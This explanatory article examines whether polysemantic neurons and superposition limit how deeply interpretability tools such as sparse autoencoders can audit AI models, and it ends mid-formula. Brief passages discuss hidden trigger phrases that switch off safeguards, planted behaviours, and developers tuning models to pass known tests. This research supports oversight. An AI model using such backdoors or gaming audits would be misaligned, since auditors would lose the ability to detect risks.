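# Whether polysemanticity limits how deeply interpretability tools can audit AI models

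## What is a polysemantic neuron, and why would an auditor care?

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. Auditors, who check AI systems for risks, are interested in it because a model's answers may not reveal everything its internals contain. One obstacle is that many neurons in a neural network are polysemantic, which means that each one responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input.

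The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) had already shown the same unit, and it explains how researchers find out what a unit responds to. They start from an image of random noise, compute how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's output, change the image to raise the output, and repeat. Because one run tends to give one kind of picture, they optimise several images together and penalise similarity between them. For unit 55, the resulting set showed cats, foxes and cars.

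Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the unit responds to some curve or sheen shared by cats and cars, because its optimised images show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common trait. Another unit in InceptionV1 responds to dog heads from any angle. Its images look different from one another, but they all show dog heads, so the unit is monosemantic. Distinguishing the two cases requires a human judgement about what counts as unrelated. Cammarata, one of the *Zoom In* researchers, now argues in the 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early examples.

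Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. An auditor who sees that neuron active learns very little about what the model is processing.

### Neurons, activations and features

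A neuron is a small calculation that multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. "Activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers that a layer outputs for a given input.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the model as a stack of blocks whose layers read from this vector and add their results back into it. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from one token's position to another's, followed by an MLP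 (multilayer perceptron) layer, which is made up of neurons. The sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far is called the residual stream, which does no processing itself.

The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the amount of information it carries. Small models have hundreds of stream dimensions and large ones can have tens of thousands, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to one.

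It makes sense to ask what one neuron in an MLP layer means, because the layer applies its activation function to each neuron separately. The same question has no good answer for one coordinate of the residual stream, because nothing distinguishes that coordinate from any other direction. An engineer could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves identically. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore reserves the word "neuron" for units like those in the MLP layer. Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, an auditor who wanted to read the residual stream would still have to find its meaningful directions some other way.

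"Feature" is the hardest word to define. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions in the same 2022 paper. The first, any function of the input, would include odd mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property that humans understand, would exclude unnamed chemical patterns that a model may represent when it predicts protein structure. They lean towards the third, which they admit is slightly circular. It defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. For an auditor's purposes, a feature is a property of the input that the model itself represents. Most researchers assume that the model represents each feature as a direction in activation space, the space of all possible lists of activations.

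In symbols, suppose that feature 1 has direction W₁ and is present with strength x₁, that feature 2 has direction W₂ and strength x₂, and so on. The layer's activations are then the sum

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

In a made-up layer of three neurons, the direction (1, 1, 0) represents "cat" and (1, 0, 1) represents "car". A photograph with a cat at strength 2 gives the activations (2, 2, 0), one with a car at strength 2 gives (2, 0, 2), and one with both at strength 1 gives (2, 1, 1). The first neuron outputs 2 every time, so an auditor who looks only at that neuron cannot tell which of the three photographs the model received. An auditor who knows the two directions can recover both strengths exactly from the whole layer. In a real model, the auditor starts without knowing the directions, and there may be far more of them than neurons.

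Polysemanticity also makes it hard to interpret the weights between neurons, which an auditor would need in order to follow the model's reasoning from one layer to the next. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection stands for 25 possible relationships, which nobody can consider individually.

### What a black-box and a white-box auditor can see

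Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify audits by the auditor's level of access. With black-box access, the auditor can choose inputs and study the system's outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the weights and activations, compute gradients (how the output would shift if some internal number changed) and train the model further. Grey-box access lies between the two. They use a separate term, outside-the-box access, for access to documents about the training data or the development process.

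*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit of an AI system should have at least black-box access. A black-box audit requires little from the developer and works on any kind of model. Its results are also more faithful to what the system does in practice than any interpretation of a neuron can be, because they consist of things the system did.

However, the guarantee covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Casper and colleagues point out that there are too many possible inputs for a finite number of queries to rule anything out without further assumptions. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve these problems, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the process that produced those decisions.

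A white-box auditor of an artificial network is in some ways better placed than a neuroscientist. As Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explains, researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. But the recordings lack a stable meaning, because the same neuron's activity can stand for different things in different contexts. This polysemanticity is a problem only for the parts of an audit that depend on interpreting the model's internal activity. An auditor does not need to know what any neuron means to search with gradients for an input that breaks the model's safeguards, or to retrain the model to bring out a dormant ability.

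### Three depths of audit

How much an auditor has to read depends on the question.

Known-target detection, the shallowest kind of audit, checks for something specified in advance. Suppose the auditor worries that a chatbot will flatter users by tailoring its answers to their politics. Casper and colleagues suggest testing whether a classifier can tell, from the model's internal activations alone, if the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If it can, the information is available to the model, but the auditor would still have to show that the model uses it.

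In open-ended discovery, the auditor isn't told what to look for. For example, a pharmacy chain might ask whether anything is wrong with an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. The assistant might steer people with headaches towards one manufacturer's brand, but no test covers that because nobody has thought of it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a related distinction between starting from a concept and looking for the part of the network that corresponds to it, and starting from the parts and trying to find out what each one does. Known-target detection can manage with the concept-first approach, but open-ended discovery relies on the parts-first approach because the auditor has no concept to start from.

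The deepest kind of audit seeks assurance that something is absent from a model. For example, an education ministry might want assurance that a homework helper contains no secret phrase that switches off its safeguards. The answer has to hold for every phrase, including those that no tester will ever type. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of the kind of claim safety requires, and notes that such claims fit badly with machine learning, which usually measures average performance on familiar data. The ministry's question is about the worst case on unfamiliar data. Olah tentatively suggests that a complete set of the model's features would let researchers go through every one, though he labels this idea highly speculative.

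*Toy Models of Superposition* had made this link the year before. Elhage and colleagues argued that if researchers could list every feature, they could begin to make statements about all of the model's computation and would have a way to catch problems that nobody had thought to look for. But a model that represents the world well will represent deception, so the absence of a "deception" feature is unlikely, and it isn't quite what an auditor needs. In a note, they suggested that it would be more useful to show that such features play no part in certain specified circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a task. To show this, an auditor would have to read the connections between features as well as the list.

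Some questions fit more than one category. In the example about politics, Casper and colleagues are most interested in what happens if the classifier fails, because that would be evidence that this kind of flattery cannot occur. This would provide assurance of absence for one narrow behaviour, and its strength would depend on how good the classifier is.

### The argument in four steps

The case that polysemanticity keeps audits shallow has four steps, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

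1. *Units mix meanings, so an auditor cannot read them one by one.* Surveys of neurons bear on this. A survey should cover weak responses as well as strong ones, since a neuron may look clean in its top examples and mixed lower down. It should also use more than one method. For the neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves, Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence, among them synthetic drawings and a set of handwritten weights that did much the same job. The step remains in dispute: Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) call polysemanticity a key barrier to interpreting language models, whereas Cammarata thinks that researchers can study most neurons directly.

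2. *Tools must therefore separate the mixtures first.* Bricken and colleagues could see no way to search the space of a model's internal states without breaking it into parts that people can understand one at a time, and they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second small network, to do the breaking. The evidence to look for is a method that gets reliable answers without this stage. One candidate is the probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a single property from the activations. High accuracy is not enough to prove the point. Olah describes how a probe can find a "dog head detector" in a layer that so far represents only snouts, fur and eyes, because those together predict a dog's head very well. Other candidates translate activations straight into sentences.

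3. *The separation is imperfect.* This is a matter of measurement. Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a good separation: people can say what makes each part active, they can say what each part does to later layers in a way that agrees with the first description, and the parts together account for a significant portion of what the layer does. The difficulty is that real models come without an answer key. Elhage and colleagues could check their toy networks because they had chosen the features themselves.

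4. *Audits that rest on the separation are therefore shallow.* Only audits can test this. The most direct trials use a planted behaviour, a hidden habit that researchers deliberately train into a model, and compare auditors who can inspect the internals with auditors who can only chat. The step does not follow from the other three by logic alone, because the amount of imperfection that an audit can tolerate varies with its depth. Someone who is checking for one named thing needs one legible entry in an otherwise poor inventory. Someone who hopes to be surprised needs descriptions accurate enough for an odd entry to stand out. For the ministry and its homework helper, a single missing entry could be the secret phrase.

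## Why do neurons respond to unrelated inputs?

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If a network uses those extra directions, some neurons have to help represent several features. The overlap also causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, the features that overlap it seem slightly present too.

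Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training very small networks on artificial features.

### The toy model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. A feature with a high S is sparse, meaning that most inputs lack it, just as most sentences don't mention any particular person. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get a shorter list, h = Wx, with only m numbers. Column i of W is the direction of feature i. The network then tries to rebuild the input from the shorter list:

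x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each feature's direction. The bias b is a number added to each reading before the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets the cost of an error on feature i.

In one experiment, a network had 20 features to represent in five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network represented the five most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other 15. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them by letting their directions overlap, beginning with the less important ones. A version without the ReLU never let directions overlap, however sparse the features were.

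Networks switch abruptly from dropping a feature to storing it in a dimension shared with others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, works through the smallest case, with two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. A network that stores one feature and always reports the other as absent has an average loss of p. It can instead give the features opposite directions, +1 and −1, so that a positive value means the first is present and a negative value means the second is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel out and the network misses both. That happens with probability p², so the average loss is 2p².

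Packing therefore has the lower loss whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, its loss is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for dropping a feature. This threshold also depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature matters a tenth as much as the first, the loss is 0.1p for dropping it and 1.1p² for packing, so packing is better only when p is below about 0.09. The best arrangement switches abruptly where the two loss curves cross. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance and found similarly sharp boundaries between dropping the second feature, packing it and giving it the dimension to itself.

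### Five features in two dimensions

With two dimensions and five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, their network arranges the directions as a regular pentagon, one every 72 degrees. Suppose that feature 1 points 10 degrees above the horizontal axis. At full strength, the five features then produce 0.98, 0.14, −0.90, −0.69 and 0.47 on the horizontal axis, and 0.17, 0.99, 0.44, −0.72 and −0.88 on the vertical one. If each axis is a neuron, both neurons respond to all five features. (The comparison is loose, since this hidden layer has no activation function and its axes are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream.)

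The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. It is cos 72° = 0.31 for neighbouring features and cos 144° = −0.81 for features two steps apart. The table shows the value the network computes for each feature in two situations, before and after it applies a bias of −0.31 and the ReLU.

| Reading for | Feature 1 alone, before | Feature 1 alone, after | Features 1 and 3, before | Features 1 and 3, after |
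|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Feature 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Feature 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Feature 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, it adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbouring feature. The bias cancels this but also lowers feature 1's own reading from 1 to 0.69, so the trained network compensates by making its directions slightly longer than 1.

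When features 1 and 3 are both active, each adds 0.31 to the reading for feature 2, giving a false reading of 0.62. Features 1 and 3 almost cancel each other out, so after the bias their readings are zero, while the reading for feature 2 is still 0.31. A better way of reading h wouldn't fix this. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, so h is the same as if feature 2 were active alone at a strength of 0.62.

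This pair is active on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs, or one in 400. Four other pairs of non-neighbours have the same problem. Pairs of neighbours are harmless at full strength. When features 1 and 2 are both active, for example, each reads 1.31 before the bias and 1.00 after it. At most one feature is active on about 98% of inputs, so the errors add little to the average loss.

Those percentages assume that features occur independently and that nobody chooses inputs to cause errors. Elhage and colleagues searched for the small input changes that would do the most damage, and found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes as superposition formed. An auditor's readings from such a layer would be reliable on typical inputs and least reliable on unusual combinations of features, which matter most when checking whether a behaviour is absent.

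The toy results show that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Cammarata now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and attributes most of the apparent mixing of concepts to neurons that grow from one concept into adjacent ones.

### Other causes of mixing

A neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that each lie exactly along one of two neurons. If the two feature directions rotate together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions remain at right angles and no information is lost. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* draws the same distinction. Superposition concerns how many features a layer represents, so it can't be established from a list of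 what each neuron responds to.

Training can also mix features by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues, who studied small networks with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had its own neuron. The networks start from random weights, and by chance several features may begin closest to the same neuron. Training that rewards sparse activity or adds noise can then keep them there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists a related hypothesis that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, makes backup copies of each feature useful. Under this hypothesis, spreading the copies across the network leaves individual neurons with several features each.

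*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats a layer's dimensions as a limited resource to be divided among features. Each feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it gets, from 0 to 1, and the fractions cannot add up to more than the layer's width. In the pentagon, each of the five features gets two fifths, which uses up both dimensions. In the paper's simplified model, the best allocation gives the most important features a whole dimension each, drops the least important and lets those in between share. Shi and colleagues explain that sharing helps only if the features' kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis is high when most of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values. This account refines the superposition hypothesis more than it competes with it, because it explains when superposition is beneficial.

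When Elhage and colleagues made features occur together often, their networks placed those features at right angles if there was room and close together if there wasn't. With still less room, the network merged a correlated pair a and b into the single direction (a + b)/√2 and stopped representing the difference between them. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) find that co-occurrence also affects the sparse autoencoders that researchers train to separate mixed features.

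Some apparent polysemanticity comes from how researchers measure it. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about rivers and about loans may be detecting the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard scores to a dataset that included words with several senses. Among neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs from this dataset shared a word form. The figure would presumably be lower in ordinary text, which isn't selected for ambiguous words.

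### Storing features and computing with them

The pentagon network only stores features and reads them back. An MLP layer also computes new features from old ones, and any interference that enters the computation can affect the result.

Elhage and colleagues therefore built a second toy network to output the absolute value of each input feature. The simple method uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They report that their networks could instead compute absolute values in superposition, with features sharing neurons. However, theory suggests that computing values takes much more room than storing them. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) for certain families of true-or-false tasks. A layer can store the answers to d such tasks in a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of d. A network with m neurons that can compute any task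 in the family is limited to roughly m²/log m answers, ignoring constants. That is far fewer than it could store, though still more than one per neuron.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, independent researcher Linda Linsefors (2026) argues that real transformers use superposition only for storage. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but none in the MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity would not have to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons for this view.

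The main one is noise. If features overlapped everywhere, in the neurons as well as in the stream, Linsefors expects there would be too much interference for the network to work. The strength of this argument depends on how many features are active at once, which nobody can count in a real model without first agreeing on what the features are. The theoretical limit above also leaves some room for features to share neurons. But one of the demonstrations that seemed to contradict Linsefors is now weaker evidence. A toy network appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced its advantage to an accidental mixing of inputs in the answers it was trained on. The advantage vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

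Linsefors also points out that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. This is because every layer of a transformer writes to the same narrow stream. But it doesn't show that the neurons need no compression. Language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons, an objection that Linsefors takes up. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build, without training, an MLP layer that stores F facts in a number of weights proportional to F log F, the best possible rate. Each neuron in a large model has thousands of weights, so a layer can store many more facts than it has neurons.

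Even so, a fact need not be a separate feature, because several neurons with broader meanings could produce it together. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This fits Linsefors's view better than it fits arbitrary packing.

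A network could tolerate interference by correcting the errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* provides some evidence that models do it anyway. It starts from a theoretical prediction that a network computing in superposition must suppress small disturbances in arbitrary directions while preserving those along feature directions, which could be real signals. The researchers nudged residual-stream activations and measured the effects. Small nudges had little effect, and the effect varied with direction, as the theory predicts. This makes Linsefors's argument against error correction less convincing, but it doesn't show that MLP neurons share features, because the nudges were applied to the residual stream, where Linsefors already expects superposition.

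The last of the four arguments is the most direct, and it relies on a count. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Linsefors and researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, published VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into components. According to Linsefors, it finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. However, the total depends on what the method treats as one component, and it would be too low if the method merged or missed some. A low total also would not make the neurons readable, because ten components spread across 20 neurons could leave every neuron mixed, as in the 45-degree turn example.

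Other researchers still assume that superposition makes neurons polysemantic, including Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They also identify a problem that would remain even if Linsefors were right. Because layers communicate through the narrow residual stream, even components with perfectly clear meanings can appear to have strong connections that do nothing useful or do harm. An auditor tracing the model's reasoning from one component to the next could mistake these connections for part of the mechanism.

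### Which mixtures can be undone?

The proposed causes lead to different predictions about what an auditor could recover from a finished model.

| Cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Superposition, including the capacity account | Separation works when few features are active at once. It fails when two combinations of features give the same activations. |
| Directions turned away from the neurons | A single rotation separates the features exactly, and there are no more features than dimensions. |
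| Accidents of training | The mixtures differ between training runs, and a change to the training could prevent them. In a finished model, recovery depends on whether the features still have distinct directions. |
| Merging of features that occur together | The auditor can recover the joint concept. The model no longer holds the difference between its parts. |
| Shared word forms | There is nothing to separate, and the neuron needs a better description. |

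One possible test for polysemantic neurons is to train the same model several times from different random starts and compare the neurons. Mixtures that arise by chance should change from run to run. Elhage and colleagues considered this test but found that correlations in the data strongly influence which features share a neuron, so a neuron that responds to the same mixture across runs could still be polysemantic.

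If superposition is the main cause, how well a tool recovers features also depends on how it reads them. For two features stored in one dimension, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains only half of the variation in each feature, however sparse the features are. A readout with a ReLU approaches 100% as the features become sparser. Many probes are linear, so a probe's failure to find a property does not show that the model lacks it. This weakens Casper and colleagues' proposed test for political flattery, which would count a classifier's failure as evidence of safety.

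The gap grows with the number of active features. Reading back every combination of k active features with one linear formula requires a layer whose width grows nearly with k². Searching for the smallest set of features that would explain the activations requires a width that grows roughly with k. With ten times as many active features, the linear formula needs a layer about 100 times as wide, and the search needs one about ten times as wide. The search is guaranteed to work only if the directions meet certain mathematical conditions, and the pentagon shows what can go wrong when they don't.

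These results assume that the auditor already knows the features' directions. Finding those directions from activations alone is harder. Shi and colleagues stress that accurate reconstruction is not enough to identify them, because different sets of directions can account for the same data.

Features may also not be directions at all. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector, which is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vector produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered the model towards its own task but produced an unrelated third behaviour when added together. If a feature were just a direction, increasing a vector's strength should produce more of the same behaviour, and adding two vectors should combine their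 behaviours. These results show that a model can respond to a direction in ways that the toy model leaves out. They do not show how models store the concepts they learn in ordinary training, because Hewitt constructed the vectors on purpose. Hewitt also accepts that linear probes and steering often work well.

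## How does dictionary learning separate the mixtures?

Dictionary learning searches for a large set of directions such that each activation is a sum of only a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains why this might recover a model's features. Superposition benefits a network only if its features are sparse, so the true features should give a sparse description of each activation. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units, called latents.

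Bricken and colleagues first tried the simpler approach of training models whose neurons never mix meanings. In some of these models, only one neuron could be active at a time, which removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain the result with a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron responds only to A, the model gets A right and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training a model to predict text therefore favors the mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that they would have to separate the mixtures after training.

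### A sparse autoencoder step by step

The first step is to run the model on a large body of text and save one layer's outputs, called activations, at every token. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes doing this for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Three billion tokens gave about 33 terabytes of compressed activations from a single layer, and ten machines with eight GPUs each can collect them in about six hours.

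The choice of text matters, because an SAE cannot learn a feature that is never active in its training data. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models on ordinary text. For the chat versions, it continued training the SAEs on user prompts and the models' own responses.

Next, the encoder turns each activation vector h into a much longer list f, with one number for each latent:

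f = σ(Eh + b)

Each row of the matrix E measures how strongly one latent's pattern is present, and b adds an offset to each measurement. The sparsifying function σ then sets most of the results to zero. In the earliest SAEs for language models, σ was a ReLU.

The decoder rebuilds the activation from this list:

h′ = Df + c

Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. The rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of a few of these directions plus a constant vector c.

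Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the average of

L = ‖h − h′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second part, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active latents, and the researcher sets its weight, λ. Without the penalty, a wide SAE could copy every activation perfectly without separating anything. McDougall and colleagues also fix the length of each column of D at 1. Otherwise, an SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving a latent's strength and doubling the length of its direction.

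Some methods are better than a simple encoder at finding sparse explanations, although finding the sparsest one is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features the model cannot access. An encoder works much like an MLP layer, so anything it can separate is probably available to the model too.

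### The five features again

In the pentagon network, about nine in ten non-zero activations come from just one feature each. These activations lie along five rays, and an SAE with one latent along each ray will have a low loss. Suppose an SAE has learned all five directions exactly. The table compares two ways it could reconstruct each of three activations, all without error.

| Features that are present | Possible explanation | Active latents | Total strength |
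|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 1 | Latent 1 at 1 (correct) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Feature 1 at 1 | Latents 2 and 5 at 1.62 each | 2 | 3.24 |
| Features 1 and 3 at 1 each | Latents 1 and 3 at 1 each (correct) | 2 | 2.00 |
| Features 1 and 3 at 1 each | Latent 2 at 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Feature 1 at 1, feature 3 at 0.5 | Latent 1 at 1, latent 3 at 0.5 (correct) | 2 | 1.50 |
| Feature 1 at 1, feature 3 at 0.5 | Latent 1 at 0.5, latent 2 at 0.31 | 2 | 0.81 |

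When only feature 1 is active, the correct explanation has the smaller penalty. Two numbers are not normally enough to determine five strengths, but in this case the preference for sparse answers makes it possible to recover them.

When features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, the wrong explanation has the smaller penalty. An auditor would see feature 2, which is absent, and miss features 1 and 3. A different λ, more training or a better encoder would not help, because feature 2 at a strength of 0.62 produces the same activation. That strength wouldn't look suspicious, since the toy features vary in strength. The auditor would need other information, such as the input or another layer.

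If feature 3 is only at half strength, both explanations use two latents, but the L1 penalty still favours the wrong one.

Five features in two dimensions is an extreme case. Exact coincidences should be much rarer in a layer with thousands of dimensions when few features are active. But near-coincidences can cause the same mistake, because a smaller penalty can outweigh a small reconstruction error in the SAE's training loss.

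### L1, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka versions

The L1 penalty also makes latents too weak, even when the SAE has found the right ones. Suppose only one latent is active, and its correct strength is a. If the SAE gives it strength f instead, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at f = 0.9, where it is 0.19, compared with 0.20 at the correct strength. With this λ, any latent that is active alone comes out 0.1 too weak, and a feature weaker than 0.1 disappears. An auditor who used these strengths to judge how strongly a model represents something would underestimate it, and the proportional error would be largest for weak features.

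TopK SAEs keep the K largest values for each token and set the rest to zero. They have no L1 penalty, so the remaining values are not shrunk. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) found that this made sparsity easier to control and gave better reconstructions for a given number of active latents. However, every token gets the same number of active latents, whether it is a comma or the key word in a legal argument.

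JumpReLU SAEs let the number of active latents vary. Each latent has its own threshold. Values above it pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. In the pentagon, the offset of −0.31 that zeroes the readings for feature 1's neighbours also lowers the reading for feature 1. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 zeroes the neighbours' readings but leaves latent 1 at 1.00. However, it would miss feature 1 at a strength of 0.3, and when features 1 and 3 are both active, it still reads them as feature 2.

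Researchers usually train JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents (L0) instead of their total strength. L0 changes in jumps, so ordinary gradients can't be used to adjust the thresholds, and training has to use approximate ones. McDougall and colleagues use a penalty that grows as L0 moves away from a chosen target. They add a second penalty on latents that are active too often, which, when strong enough, could eliminate every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens.

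Matryoshka SAEs address feature absorption, a problem with wide dictionaries. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for "animal" and another for "dog". Since every dog is an animal, the SAE can use one fewer active latent on dogs by adding the animal direction to the "dog" latent and leaving the "animal" latent inactive. An auditor who used the "animal" latent to search for text about animals would then miss the dogs. Matryoshka training orders the latents and requires an initial group, such as the first few thousand, to rebuild the activation without the rest. If "animal" is in that group and "dog" is not, the "animal" latent has to be active on dogs too.

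According to Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Matryoshka training helps SAEs find more useful concepts and resolves certain flaws in the company's earlier SAEs. McDougall and colleagues are more cautious in the technical paper, listing as an open question whether Matryoshka training resolves feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small SAE splits into several narrower ones in a wider SAE.

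### Choosing the width and the sparsity

The researcher has to choose the number of latents and how many should be active at once, and there is no test for which choices are right. McDougall and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how to reliably measure an SAE's quality. Their two main measures of reconstruction are the share of the variation in activations that the SAE fails to reproduce and the rise in the model's prediction error when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

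A change to an SAE can improve one of these measures while barely affecting another. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three of Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models. In the smallest model, they compared targets of 80 and 160 active latents. The higher target made little difference to the share of variation explained but generally brought the model's predictions closer to normal. The SAE with the lower target therefore seems to have missed something small that affected the predictions. Reconstructions of the first two layers preserved most of the model's performance, those of the next few did much worse, and later ones gradually improved. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a good score at one layer applies to another.

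A wider dictionary is not always better. He and colleagues found that, for the outputs of attention layers, an SAE with about 65,000 latents preserved performance less consistently than one with 16,000. They suggest feature splitting and absorption as possible reasons. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) warns that an SAE with an incorrect L0 learns incorrect features, so researchers can't set sparsity solely by how much detail they want.

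During training, some latents stop responding to anything. Bricken and colleagues reset these "dead" latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), another set of SAEs for Alibaba's models, adds a training loss to prevent most dead latents.

### Naming and scoring latents

A trained SAE provides directions but does not label what they represent. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, it completes decomposition, the first step of reverse engineering, but description and validation still have to be done.

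To describe a latent, researchers usually begin with the passages in which it is most active. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, also look at passages with progressively weaker activity and at the output tokens that the latent makes more or less likely. The weaker examples matter because, as they note, small activations are often polysemantic. (Whether latents are purer than neurons overall is a separate question.)

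Nobody can read examples for a million latents, so researchers give a language model the passages that activate each latent and ask for a short description of what they have in common. McDougall and colleagues then test the description by giving it to a model with a shuffled list of passages, some of which activate the latent, and asking the model to pick those out. Latents that were active less often scored slightly better.

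A high score means that the description predicts when the latent is active on passages like those in the test. It is weak evidence about unusual inputs, and it doesn't show how the latent affects the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Mencattini and colleagues worked out how a valid measure of polysemanticity should change as an SAE's sparsity and reconstruction error change. None of the widely used measures clearly passed their check, and scores based on language models' descriptions did worse than much simpler ones.

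Steering tests what a latent does. The steering vector is a multiple of the latent's direction d:

h → h + αd

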